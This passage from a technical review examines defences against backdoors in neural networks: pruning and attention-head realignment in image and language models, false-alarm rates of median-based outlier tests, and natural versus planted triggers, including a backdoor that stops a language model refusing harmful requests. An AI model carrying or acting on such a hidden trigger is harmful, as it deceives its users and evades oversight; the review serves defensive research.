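*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 repair methods in 122,236 experiments with eight attacks, three datasets and four architectures. The methods included CLP and the batch-normalisation rule, both with u = 3 throughout. Both had a low median attack success rate, but also a long tail of cases in which much of the backdoor survived.

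The batch-normalisation rule lost little accuracy in nearly all settings. CLP's median loss was similar, but its losses varied far more, and on the EfficientNet architecture even the median rose considerably. Channels with high bounds evidently contribute to accuracy in that network, so the accuracy lost through a component false alarm depends on the architecture.

The results also depended on the attack. Zheng and colleagues had used the batch-normalisation rule to reduce the Blended attack's success rate to 2.7 per cent in their own tests, but in the larger comparison the rule did worse against Blended than all seven other leading methods. None of the newer pruning methods had better median results than Fine-Pruning, a 2018 method that removes the channels least active on clean images and then briefly retrains the network.

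Dunnett and colleagues offer a reason for the uneven results. Pruning works best if a few channels carry the backdoor and the rest have nothing to do with it. But in the plots that Zheng and colleagues published for CLP, most channels react at least slightly to the trigger, and they do not form two separate groups.

Dunnett and colleagues also point out that a defender cannot measure the attack success rate without the trigger. A user who lowers u can therefore see the drop in accuracy but can't tell how much safer the network has become. Even when the trigger no longer led to the target class, the repaired networks often still misclassified the triggered images.

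### Realigning attention heads

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, repair suspicious components of language models instead of deleting them. They compared attention heads' patterns by cosine similarity and found that a trigger makes many heads focus on the same words. In a Llama 2 model with a rare word as the trigger, the most similar 1 per cent of head pairs had similarities above 0.91 on clean texts and above 0.99 on texts with the trigger.

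The defence monitors the similarities while the model is in use. If a text makes them unusually high, the defence uses that text to give each head a safety score:

safety score = 1 − (0.7 × highest similarity to another head + 0.3 × relative importance)

The relative importance measures how strongly the head's output affects the model's error, as a share of the highest value for any head. A head is suspicious if its score is below 0.3 and safe if it is above 0.7. For example, a head with a similarity of 0.99 and an importance of 0.5 scores 0.16, so it is suspicious. Because the cut-off does not depend on the other heads' scores, suspicious heads cannot mask one another.

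The score can also flag useful heads. A head with a similarity of 0.91 and an importance of 0.25 scores 0.29, just below the cut-off, and 1 per cent of pairs had a similarity above 0.91 on clean texts. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 1,024 heads, so if the defence compares each head with all the others, an average head has about ten partners above 0.91 without any trigger.

The repair first trains the suspicious heads until their attention resembles the average of the safe heads. It then fine-tunes the model on a small number of clean examples, with a learning rate 40 times lower for suspicious heads than for safe ones, so that the backdoor does not return. The table shows averages over all the attacks and tasks that Jin and colleagues tested.

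| Model and type of task | Attack success before | Attack success after both steps | Accuracy lost after realignment only | Accuracy lost after both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, classification | 95% | 16% | 7.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Llama 2 7B, classification | 83% | 24% | 3.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Llama 2 7B, text generation | 92% | 18% | 8.4 points | 2.1 points |
| Mistral 7B, text generation | 95% | 17% | 10.7 points | 3.7 points |

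Realignment accounts for most of the drop in the attack success rate, but also for most of the lost accuracy. Jin and colleagues explain that the suspicious heads also carry information the model needs for its ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning recovers most of the lost accuracy, but fine-tuning alone left BERT's attack success rate at 51 per cent. Jin and colleagues varied the cut-off on five attacks. Raising it from 0.3 gave little further protection against four of them, and the choice of cut-off hardly affected the final accuracy.

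The defence removes the backdoor much less completely than pruning did on images. After the repair, the trigger still worked about one time in five. The defence also cannot begin until someone sends the model a text with the trigger.

### When harmless outliers become expensive

The strongest evidence on how much these repairs harm a clean model comes from Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*. For each backdoored classifier, they trained a twin by the same recipe with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor, and applied the same defence to both. On CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, Fine-Pruning raised the accuracy of the backdoored models by 0.2 points on average but lowered that of the clean twins by 1.05. Tests on backdoored models alone would miss this loss.

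The choice of cut-off mattered more. Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes neurons for which small changes to the weights cause many errors. The clean twins lost 2.5 points with the cut-off that worked best against the known trigger, and 6.4 points when Xu and colleagues chose the cut-off without knowing the trigger, as a real user must.

If a share p of the models that a user repairs have backdoors, the expected loss of accuracy per model is

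(1 − p) × loss on a clean model + p × loss on a backdoored model

Suppose one model in a hundred has a backdoor. Adversarial Neuron Pruning with the better cut-off lost 2.5 points on clean models and 6.5 on backdoored ones, so the expected loss is 2.5 points, nearly all of it from clean models. When backdoors are rarer, the case for pruning without proof depends more on how much pruning harms clean models.

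Testing first can reduce this loss even if the test is poor. In the same experiments, Neural Cleanse flagged 5 of the 11 clean twins, and those 5 lost an average of 2.7 points when it repaired them. That is about 1.2 points per model over all 11, compared with 3.4 when the repair was forced on a clean model regardless of the test.

Pruning lowers a clean model's accuracy more when clean data is scarce, because the user cannot retrain the network properly afterwards. Xu and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning reduced a clean model's accuracy by 3.8 points when the user had 1 per cent of the clean data and by 0.3 points when the user had all of it. CLP and the two pre-activation rules involve no retraining, so their users have to accept any loss of accuracy.

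A low cut-off has a similar effect. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applied a version of CLP with u = 1 to models that process images and text. On normally distributed scores, that cut-off removes 16 per cent of each layer's channels, over a hundred times as many as u = 3. Researchers have evidently still not settled on an appropriate value four years after CLP appeared.

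Pruning does the most damage to a network when the backdoor is spread across many components. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested Fine-Pruning on networks that locate objects in images. On three of them, the attack success rate fell below 50 per cent only after the method had pruned more than 50 to 70 per cent, and by then the networks had largely stopped working.

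*ToxScreen* (2026) found both patterns in language models. For a backdoor that stops the model from refusing harmful requests, removing whole attention heads or layers damaged the backdoor sooner than the model's general ability. Pruning individual weights throughout the model reduced this backdoor's success rate to about 2 per cent, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to about 0.30, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. A backdoor that changes the sentiment of the model's answers survived pruning and in some cases grew stronger as the model deteriorated.

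### What pruning leaves unanswered

Pruning does not reveal whether the model had a backdoor. If a rule flags a few channels in almost every clean network, flagging a few in a suspect network is hardly any evidence of a backdoor. Accuracy on clean images also changes little after pruning, whether or not there was one. A drop in the attack success rate would show that there was, but the user cannot measure it without the trigger. Trigger inversion produces a candidate trigger to test, while CLP produces only a list of channels.

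This is acceptable to a user who only wants a safer copy of one model, but not to someone who must decide whether to keep buying from the supplier or find out whether an attacker has manipulated the model's past decisions. That person could run the original alongside the pruned copy, since an input on which the two disagree might contain the trigger. But if pruning has reduced accuracy by one percentage point, the copies disagree on at least one ordinary image in a hundred, and a rare trigger would be hard to find among those harmless disagreements.

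## How often does the rule flag a clean model?

A user who prunes suspicious channels can tolerate false alarms, but a user who must accept or reject the whole model needs to know how often the median rule rejects a clean model. That rate depends on the number of components, the shape of the clean distribution and the error in the MAD.

### More components, more false alarms

The simplest case has independent, normally distributed scores whose centre and spread are known exactly. With a cut-off of 2 on the low side only, each harmless component has a 2.275 per cent chance of a false alarm. A clean model passes only if all its N components do, so

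chance of a model false alarm = 1 − (1 − 0.02275)^N

| Components | Clean models flagged | Average number of components flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 0.2 |
| 43 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 65 | 78% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.3 |
| 1,283 | practically all | 29 |

Dependence between the scores changes these figures, but the rate cannot exceed N × 2.275 per cent, which is 23 per cent for ten components.

The clean models in the Neural Cleanse experiments were flagged much less often than they would have been if their scores were normally distributed. With normal scores, the chance that the digit, traffic-sign and PubFig models would all stay below the cut-off of 2 was only 7 per cent. For the clean YouTube Face model, which has 1,283 classes, the chance was less than one in a trillion.

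None of the 1,283 classes in the clean version crossed the cut-off, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a false alarm per class was below 0.23 per cent, a tenth of the value for a normal distribution. In the backdoored version, 23 harmless classes crossed it, a rate of about 1.8 per cent. A false alarm rate measured on one network may therefore not hold for another of the same design.

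### A cut-off that grows with the number of components

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, point out that any fixed cut-off fails if there are enough components, because the chance that at least one harmless score exceeds it approaches certainty. They therefore calculate the cut-off from N by the same reasoning as the p-value of the largest score, but with a normal curve in place of the Gamma. If Φ(c) is the share of the normal curve below c, a model false alarm rate of β requires

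Φ(c)^N = 1 − β

c = Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^(1/N))

For ten components and a β of 0.05, the term in brackets is 0.95^(1/10) = 0.9949, and that share of the normal curve lies below 2.57.

| Components | Cut-off for a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.57 |
| 43 | 3.04 |
| 90 | 3.25 |
| 1,283 | 3.94 |
| 2,622 | 4.11 |

The cut-off grows slowly, but even this increase can make the rule miss a backdoor. The target class in the backdoored YouTube Face model had an index of 3.91, so a cut-off of 3.94 would have narrowly missed it. The rule would still have flagged the released traffic-sign model, which had 43 classes and an index of 3.65.

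UMD, the detector that uses this formula, is designed for backdoors with any number of source classes, each with its own target class. It searches for a trigger for every ordered pair of classes and selects a group of pairs whose triggers also work on the other pairs in the group. It then estimates the median and the MAD from the reciprocal trigger sizes of all the pairs outside the group and computes one anomaly index from the group's median. A single harmless pair with a small trigger therefore cannot cause an alarm. With ten classes, the cut-off is about 3.2.

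Xiang and colleagues compared UMD with Neural Cleanse and the class-pair detector from 2020, setting all three to a nominal false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Imagenette is a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

| Detector | Clean CIFAR-10 models flagged | Clean traffic-sign models flagged | Clean Imagenette models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Class-pair detector from 2020 | 30% | 80% | 20% |
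| UMD | 10% | 10% | 20% |

There were ten clean CIFAR-10 models, and the other percentages are consistent with groups of ten. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would flag at least one model in 40 per cent of such groups, so UMD's results on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs are compatible with its target. UMD runs two kinds of trigger search and raises an alarm if either finds a backdoor. If the two searches were independent and each had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, UMD would flag 9.75 per cent of clean models.

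The number of components does not explain the results for Neural Cleanse. The calculation for normal scores predicts three times as many false alarms for traffic signs as for CIFAR-10, but this test produced only a quarter as many for traffic signs as for CIFAR-10.

A simpler version of UMD shows that adjusting for the number of components is not enough. When Xiang and colleagues applied a MAD test directly to the triggers of all class pairs, again aiming for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it flagged all ten clean CIFAR-10 models. Other confidence levels did not solve the problem. The class-pair detector from 2020, which fits a Gamma curve to similar scores, flagged three of the ten. Xiang and colleagues explain that some harmless pairs have small triggers even in a clean model. Such pairs make the tail of the clean distribution longer than that of a normal curve.

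### Skewed scores

An exponential distribution shows how much the shape matters. It starts at zero, where it is densest, and has a long tail on the right. If the mean is 1, the probability of a score above x is e^(−x), and the median is ln 2, or 0.693. Half of the scores must lie within one MAD of the median, so the MAD, written m, satisfies

e^(−(ln 2 − m)) − e^(−(ln 2 + m)) = ½

The left side simplifies to (e^m − e^(−m)) ÷ 2, which equals ½ when m is 0.481. Multiplying m by 1.4826 gives a rescaled MAD of 0.713.

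With a cut-off of 2, the upper limit is 0.693 + 2 × 0.713 = 2.12. The share of harmless scores above it is e^(−2.12), or 12 per cent, five times the share for a normal curve. A detector that looks for large scores would flag 72 per cent of clean models with ten components. The lower limit is 0.693 − 2 × 0.713 = −0.73. No score can be negative, so a detector that looks for small scores would never flag anything.

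Using the cut-off that suits N normal scores does not help much if the scores are exponential:

| Components | Cut-off for normal scores | Clean models flagged if scores are exponential | Cut-off that would give 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.57 | 57% | 6.4 |
| 43 | 3.04 | 92% | 8.5 |
| 1,283 | 3.94 | practically all | 13.2 |

The cut-off has to rise much faster for the exponential distribution because its tail is much longer, so no single formula in N can work for every kind of score.

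The same difficulty arises outside machine learning. Pang, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, looked for faulty charging cycles in batteries and found that, when the measurements were not normally distributed, the constant 1.4826 produced more false alarms than a constant matched to the distribution. However, changing the constant rescales every anomaly index by the same factor, which has the same effect as changing the cut-off. It cannot correct for a distribution with a long tail on one side and a short one on the other.

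### The ceiling on small scores

The exponential example is an extreme case of a limit that applies to any score that cannot be negative, such as a trigger size. The smallest possible score is zero, so at the small end

anomaly index = (median − score) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD) ≤ median ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

For exponential scores, this ceiling is 0.693 ÷ 0.713 = 0.97. It is 4.87 for the released traffic-sign model, whose class scores vary less relative to their median. The ceiling is always at least 0.67, because at least half of the scores lie between zero and the median, so the MAD cannot exceed the median.

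A cut-off of 2 can flag a small score only if the median is more than 2.97 times the MAD. Users can check this from the list of scores before they trust the result. If the median is not that large, the detector will pass every model with such scores, including backdoored ones, so its false alarm rate of zero is not evidence that it works.

The clean YouTube Face model probably passed because none of its classes had an unusually small trigger, rather than because its ceiling was too low. The target class in the backdoored version reached an index of 3.91, so that version's ceiling was at least 3.91. The clean version's ceiling was also well above 2, unless its trigger sizes were far more spread out.

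### Sizes, logarithms and reciprocals

UMD and the class-pair detector from 2020 use reciprocals, which have no such ceiling but turn small differences between small triggers into large differences between scores. Logarithms also remove the ceiling, because the logarithm of a size near zero is a large negative number, but they magnify those differences less.

Suppose a ten-class model has a planted trigger of size 2, and the harmless classes have trigger sizes of 20, 30, 45, 60, 80, 100, 130, 170 and 220. The table gives the anomaly index of the three smallest triggers on each scale.

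| Trigger size | Index from sizes | Index from logarithms | Index from reciprocals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (planted) | 1.0 | 3.3 | 40 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

With a cut-off of 2, the rule misses the backdoor when applied to sizes, flags only the backdoor when applied to their logarithms, and flags both the backdoor and a harmless class when applied to their reciprocals. The ranking of the classes is the same each time.

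The choice between sizes and reciprocals can also change the verdict on a clean model. If the ten-digit example from the beginning had a harmless trigger of size 49 instead of the planted one of size 16, that class would have an index of 1.8 with sizes and 2.3 with reciprocals. The rule would therefore flag the clean model only if it used reciprocals.

For clean models whose trigger sizes follow an exponential distribution, a cut-off of 2 for small triggers gives the following rates:

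| Scale | Harmless classes flagged | Clean ten-class models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithms | 6.9% | 51% |
| Reciprocals | 21% | 91% |

A detector's false alarm rate can range from zero to nine in ten even when the networks, the triggers and the cut-off stay the same. Two papers that both report "a MAD test with a cut-off of 2" may therefore be describing very different tests.

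An analyst can use the data to choose the scale. Pang and colleagues used the Yeo–Johnson transformation, a family of curves that includes one close to the logarithm, and picked the curve that brought their measurements closest to a normal distribution. This worked well for a skewed battery measurement taken over hundreds of charging cycles. Ten classes give much less information about the right curve, and a backdoored class among them would influence the choice.

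### A spread estimated from ten classes

The calculations so far assume that the median and the MAD are known exactly, but a detector must estimate them from the suspect model. With ten classes, the MAD is the average of the fifth and sixth smallest distances from the median, so it depends heavily on a few ordinary classes.

The clean ten-digit example has trigger sizes of 49, 52, 58, 61, 63, 64, 66, 69, 71 and 75, and its MAD is 5.5. If the 58 changes to 61 and the 69 to 66, the median stays at 63.5 but the MAD falls to 2.5. The index of the smallest trigger rises from 1.8 to 3.9 and that of the next smallest from 1.4 to 3.1, so the rule now flags both classes even though their own trigger sizes have not changed.

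Over many models, errors in the MAD raise the average false-alarm rate, because underestimates add more false alarms than overestimates remove. For ten normal scores, the typical error is about 37 per cent. If the MAD is too small by that much, a cut-off of 2 works like one of 1.26 and flags 66 per cent of clean models. If it is too large by the same amount, the cut-off works like one of 2.74 and flags 3 per cent. These rates average 35 per cent, compared with 21 per cent when the MAD is exactly right.

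Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulations include this error. The next table compares their cut-offs with those from the formula, adapted to count outliers on both sides. Each cut-off is meant to flag at least one score in 5 per cent of clean samples.

| Scores | Centre and spread known | Median and MAD estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.80 | 4.19 |
| 40 | 3.22 | 3.60 |

As the number of scores grows from ten to forty, the formula's cut-off rises but the simulated cut-off falls. More scores mean more chances of a false alarm but also make the MAD more precise, and in this range the gain in precision has the larger effect. The formula's 2.57 is therefore too low for a ten-class model, even when the scores are normally distributed.

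The estimate fails when more than half of the scores are equal, because the MAD is then zero. Suppose a detector counts how many of 20 test images a candidate trigger sends to each class, and ten classes score 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The median and the MAD are both zero. The four classes with counts above zero have an infinite index, and for the other six the formula divides zero by zero. The program may flag those four classes or stop with an error, depending on how it handles division by zero.

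If one of the zeros becomes a 1, the median and the MAD both rise to 0.5, and the rule flags only the classes with counts of 2 and 3. A minimum for the spread, like the one Khilar set for the standard deviations of individual tokens, can prevent such jumps, but it is another setting that affects the false alarm rate.

### Remedies for skew

A simple correction for skewed scores is to calculate a separate MAD for each side of the median. The lower MAD is the median distance of the scores below the median, and the upper MAD is the same for those above it. For the exponential distribution, they are 0.405 and 0.693. With a cut-off of 2, the share of harmless scores flagged at the high end falls from 12 to 6.4 per cent. At the low end, the maximum anomaly index rises only from 0.97 to 1.15, which is still below the cut-off, so the rule cannot flag a small trigger. Each MAD also uses only half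 of the scores, so the estimate is even less reliable for ten classes.

The adjusted boxplot, which Mia Hubert and Ellen Vandervieren introduced in 2008, measures the skew and moves the limits accordingly. An ordinary boxplot marks values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles. Pang and colleagues found that this rule wrongly flagged up to about 5 per cent of normal battery cycles. The adjusted version uses the medcouple, a measure of skew that compares every score above the median with every score below it:

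(distance above the median − distance below the median) ÷ (sum of the two distances)

The medcouple is the median of this ratio over all such pairs. It is zero for a symmetric distribution, positive if the right tail is longer, and always between −1 and 1. If the medcouple M is positive, the limits are

lower limit = first quartile − 1.5 × e^(−4M) × interquartile range

upper limit = third quartile + 1.5 × e^(3M) × interquartile range

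For the exponential distribution, the medcouple M is exactly ⅓, which moves the upper limit from 3.0 to 5.9. The share of harmless scores above the limit drops from 4.8 to 0.28 per cent, so a detector that looks for large scores would flag about 3 per cent of clean ten-class models if the quartiles and M were known exactly. The lower limit is −0.15, still below zero. In the earlier example with a planted trigger of size 2, the lower limit is −37, so the adjusted boxplot misses the backdoor, as the median rule does.

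The medcouple also has a breakdown point of 25 per cent, half that of the median and the MAD. It therefore suits detectors that flag large scores and have many components, when few backdoors are likely. Detectors that search for small triggers need a different scale more than different limits.

Researchers can also choose a new cut-off for each situation. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, applied a MAD test to the reciprocal trigger sizes of all class pairs. They used a cut-off of 7 for most kinds of trigger but lowered it to 3 for a trigger that warps the whole image. With that trigger, harmless pairs also had small trigger sizes, so backdoored pairs stood out less.

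Li and colleagues divide by the plain MAD, so their cut-offs correspond to anomaly indices of 4.7 and 2.0. If the 90 scores of a clean ten-class model were independent and normal, the higher cut-off would flag about 0.01 per cent of clean models and the lower one 86 per cent. The true rates are probably different because reciprocals are skewed, but the gap shows how strongly the false-alarm rate depends on the cut-off. An inspector does not know what kind of trigger to expect, so would have to use the lower cut-off to be sure of catching the warping trigger.

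Experiments by Li and colleagues also suggest a way to check an alarm without changing the cut-off. In a model where every class was a target, the test correctly flagged the pair from class 0 to class 1, with a recovered trigger of size 3.0, but also flagged the harmless pair from class 8 to class 1, with a trigger of size 8.0. If both pairs had belonged to the backdoor, one small trigger should have worked for images from both source classes. The smallest trigger that worked for both had a size of 27, so they kept the pair with the smaller trigger and rejected the other. This check needs at least two flagged pairs with the same target class.

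### What an index above 2 means

Wang and colleagues took an index above 2 to mean a more than 95 per cent probability that the class is an outlier, and an index above 3 to mean a more than 99.7 per cent probability that the model is backdoored. Both figures come from the normal curve, where 95 per cent of values lie within about two standard deviations of the centre and 99.7 per cent within three. They describe how often a harmless score stays inside the limits, not how likely a score outside the limits is to be harmless.

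In a clean model with 1,283 classes and normally distributed scores, about 29 classes will fall below the median with an index above 2, and the probability that any of them is the target of a backdoor is zero. In the backdoored YouTube Face model, 24 classes had an index above 2 at the small end, and only one of them (4 per cent) was the target. Calling all 24 "outliers" because they crossed the cut-off would make the statement true by definition, and the 95 per cent figure would be irrelevant.

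*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) repeats the misreading almost word for word. In the study, vehicles jointly train a network to recognise malicious messages, while an attacker changes the positions recorded in some training messages and labels them harmless. The defence applies the MAD rule to the positions and deletes every training example with an index above 2. This improved the detection of malicious messages by an average of 38.8 per cent, so the rule can be useful even when its users misinterpret the index.

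The paper also describes the index incorrectly. Demir and colleagues divide the distance from the median by the MAD and then multiply by 1.4826, instead of dividing by both. If their program does the same, their cut-off of 2 is equivalent to a correctly calculated anomaly index of 0.91, and on normally distributed data it would delete 36 per cent of harmless values.

As in the example of the consumer protection authority, the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are. Let p be the share of models with a backdoor, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean models that it flags. Then

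probability of a backdoor after an alarm = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that 1 per cent of models have a backdoor and the detector catches all of them. Suppose also that f is 16 per cent, the share of clean models that the basic version of Neural Cleanse flagged in the 2020 CIFAR-10 comparison. Among 10,000 models, the detector flags all 100 backdoored ones and 1,584 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 6 per cent of the flagged models have a backdoor.

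| Share of models with a backdoor | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 86% |

Many experiments use about as many backdoored models as clean ones, which corresponds to the last row. An alarm from the same detector is much less likely to be correct for someone who downloads models from a source where backdoors are rare. It still raises the probability of a backdoor from 1 per cent to 6 per cent, which may justify a closer look.

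If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, a flagged model has at least a 95 per cent chance of having one only if the detector flags no more than about one clean model in 1,900. With 43 independent, normally distributed scores, that would require a cut-off of 4.2, which would miss the backdoor in the released traffic-sign model.

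## Are outliers in clean models false alarms or real weaknesses?

The trigger recovered from a flagged clean model may send most new images to the flagged class, even though nobody planted it. This is called a natural backdoor, and researchers disagree about whether detecting one counts as a false alarm.

### Where natural backdoors come from

Some natural backdoors exist because two classes look alike. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean TrojAI model with two classes of blue octagon that differ only in the small symbol at the centre. Trigger inversion produced a patch that resembled the second class's symbol. The patch made the network classify octagons from the first class as the second, and a person might also be unsure which class the patched octagons belonged to.

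A class can also have a feature so distinctive that adding a small piece of it to other images can make a clean network assign them to that class. Liu, Shen and colleagues show that a patch of 25 by 25 pixels containing the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird, made a clean network label 78 per cent of hummingbird photographs as juncos. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, found a similar weakness in clean CIFAR-10 networks. Most of the deer in that dataset have antlers, and adding a shape like an antler could make a network label up to 80 per cent of other images as deer.

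A third cause is a shortcut, a pattern that happens to accompany a class in the training data but doesn't define it. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed a downloaded classifier's prediction from positive to negative about 90 per cent of the time.

Their experiments suggest that the data matter more than the network. They constructed four triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures, then tried them on other networks trained on the same images. Most of the triggers still succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time, and the weakest results were around 50 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When they retrained one network with different settings, smaller training batches reduced the success rates by about 20 percentage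 points, but the triggers still worked on roughly half of the images or more.

### Why a well-calibrated test still raises the alarm

Trigger inversion looks for a small change that makes the network predict a given class, whether that change is a planted sticker or a natural feature such as an antler. Liu, Lee and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a network backdoored with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target class. Depending on the random starting point, the search had a 60 per cent chance of recovering something close to the rectangle and a 40 per cent chance of recovering what looked like a wing.

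A better-fitted distribution does not help, because a class with a tiny natural trigger is a real outlier, like the easily recognised classes that mislead MM-BD. The detector could instead learn its distribution from many clean models, including those with natural backdoors. A significance level of 5 per cent would then flag 5 per cent of clean models, as intended. But these would be the models with the smallest natural triggers, and the cut-off would miss any planted trigger larger than theirs.

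Liu, Shen and colleagues estimate that up to 40 per cent of the 552 clean models in the second round of TrojAI had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. The planted triggers covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a detector had to allow triggers of up to 3,200 pixels to find them all. With that limit, the ABS detector could flag more than 400 of the clean models.

A shortage of clean images has a similar effect. In the fourth round, the organisers supplied only two to five images per class, and a search can easily find a pattern that works on so few. Unlike natural backdoors, some of these patterns would fail on new images, so they are false alarms by any standard.

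### Fifty-six models that nobody tampered with

Tao and colleagues carried out the main study of natural backdoors. They downloaded 56 normally trained models: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse computer code. They then checked whether the kinds of trigger used in 20 published backdoor attacks also existed in models that no one had attacked.

They define a model as having a backdoor if it is accurate on ordinary inputs but one fixed transformation makes it misclassify most inputs from a source class, while people would still recognise the original class. The transformation may be a fixed patch, or a rule that places a different patch on each image. The definition does not depend on how the backdoor arose. They could not ask people about every image, so they used a distance limit instead and accepted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than the planted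 trigger of the same kind.

For each image model, the researchers tried five or six random target classes with triggers meant for all source classes, and three to five random pairs of source and target classes. They built most triggers from 100 or 300 images and measured success on the whole test set, to exclude patterns that work only on the images used to build them. The table covers the 20 CIFAR-10 models and triggers meant for all source classes, and uses the highest success rate found for each model.

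| Kind of trigger | Average success | Lowest among the 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 88% | 76% |
| Half of the image replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Faint pattern blended over the image | 86% | 61% |
| Colour filter | 68% | 30% |
| Slight warping | 32% | 19% |

Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors in 56 models, with at least one in every model. Some natural triggers were smaller than planted ones. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9 per cent of the image, made a public ImageNet classifier assign 94 per cent of the 50,000 validation images to one class. A planted patch from an earlier attack covered 4.6 per cent of the image. Tao and colleagues conclude that warping backdoors, unlike the other types, do not occur naturally.

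The finding that every model is vulnerable depends partly on a broad definition of vulnerability. A trigger that replaces half of a car with half of an aeroplane will confuse almost any classifier, and people would probably no longer see only a car. The results for small patches are more convincing, because a small patch leaves nearly the whole image visible.

The study also does not show how often an outlier test would flag these models. If every class in a model has an equally small natural trigger, the model is highly vulnerable but contains no outlier. A natural backdoor therefore causes a false alarm only when its trigger is unusually small compared with those of the model's other classes.

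### Tampering and vulnerability

For an auditor who wants to know whether someone tampered with a model, an alarm set off by a natural feature such as an antler is a false alarm. Liu, Shen and colleagues take this view and argue that a model's creator is not to blame for similarities between birds. They compare backdoor detectors to virus scanners, which people stop trusting after too many false warnings. They also think a user can handle a model with a natural backdoor cautiously but should not use one that an attacker has altered.

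A user who asks whether a small patch can control the model needs to know only how the model behaves, so for this user an alarm on a clean model is a real finding. Tao and colleagues take this view. They compare natural backdoors to security holes in ordinary software, which are usually accidental but which attackers still exploit. Neural Cleanse relies on the same argument when it replies that users benefit from a warning about vulnerable classes.

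A planted backdoor can still be more dangerous than a natural one, because whoever planted it already knows the trigger and presumably intends to use it. To exploit a natural backdoor, an attacker must first find the trigger, and Tao and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model and a few sample inputs. Those requirements are easy to meet when the model is public. Even a private model may be vulnerable, because a trigger found on one network often works on others trained on the same data.

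Papers also disagree about whether natural or planted backdoors are easier to remove. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) excludes natural backdoors from its task because, according to earlier work, ordinary defensive training largely eliminates them but not planted ones, and natural triggers tend to fail in the physical world. Liu, Shen and colleagues found instead that planted backdoors were easier to remove. They repaired five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models by training them to ignore the recovered triggers, then measured how large a new trigger had to be.

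| Kind of backdoor | Trigger size before repair | Trigger size after repair | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 25.8 | 60.2 | 2.8 points |
| Planted | 19 | 97 | 1.0 points |

The planted backdoors were easier to repair, and repairing them reduced accuracy less. This is only a first indication, from five models of each kind, but it makes sense if a natural trigger uses features that the network needs. Experiments by Tao and colleagues also suggest that natural triggers are hard to remove. Fine-Pruning left natural patch triggers as effective as before. Retraining a network against newly generated patches worked better, reducing the patches' success rate from 95 to 27 per cent and accuracy from 93.1 to 91.0 per cent, but it had no effect on triggers that replace half the image. These tests altered digital images, so they do not test the claim that natural triggers fail when printed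 and photographed.

Nearly all benchmarks score detectors on the auditor's question, which is whether someone tampered with the model. TrojAI labels a model by whether the evaluators poisoned it, so an alarm on a clean model counts as an error even if the recovered trigger works perfectly. The tests of Neural Cleanse, ABS and TABOR use the same standard. In TrojAI's third round, the organisers trained the models to resist small malicious changes to their inputs, partly to suppress natural triggers. This made it easier to tell which models they had poisoned, but it also removed weaknesses that a user might want to know about.

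Tao and colleagues count natural backdoors as real weaknesses, which is how a model's user would see them. In their 56 models, the search used by Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors, ABS found 53 and a third method, DualTanh, found 65, while their own detectors found 315. Neural Cleanse therefore missed more than nine in ten of the weaknesses that matter to a user, although an auditor looking only for planted backdoors would prefer the low count, because each natural backdoor found would be a false alarm.

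### Checks on the trigger and on single neurons

Auditors need a second check that separates planted triggers from natural ones, and one possibility is to look at the trigger itself. Guo, Wang and colleagues ran the Neural Cleanse search on a clean and a backdoored traffic-sign network and examined the patterns that did not belong to the planted trigger. Some were scattered over the image or very large, while others were compact but covered the sign itself. The researchers regard all of these as triggers of natural backdoors.

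TABOR therefore penalises large, scattered and obstructing patterns during the search. It also replaces trigger size with a new score:

score = log(share of the image covered) + log(scatter) − log(success rate) − log(accuracy with the trigger area blanked out) − log(success of the trigger's key features alone)

TABOR gives a low score to a compact trigger that works well and leaves the sign readable, then applies the usual MAD test. In these experiments, Neural Cleanse flagged the clean traffic-sign model and TABOR did not, but a single model provides little evidence about the false alarm rate.

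The explanation is also incomplete. A very large pattern cannot set off a rule that flags small triggers, so such a pattern explains a missed backdoor better than a false alarm. TABOR can dismiss a pattern in the middle of the sign only because it assumes that attackers put simple shapes in the corner of the image. An attacker who knew this could put the trigger elsewhere.

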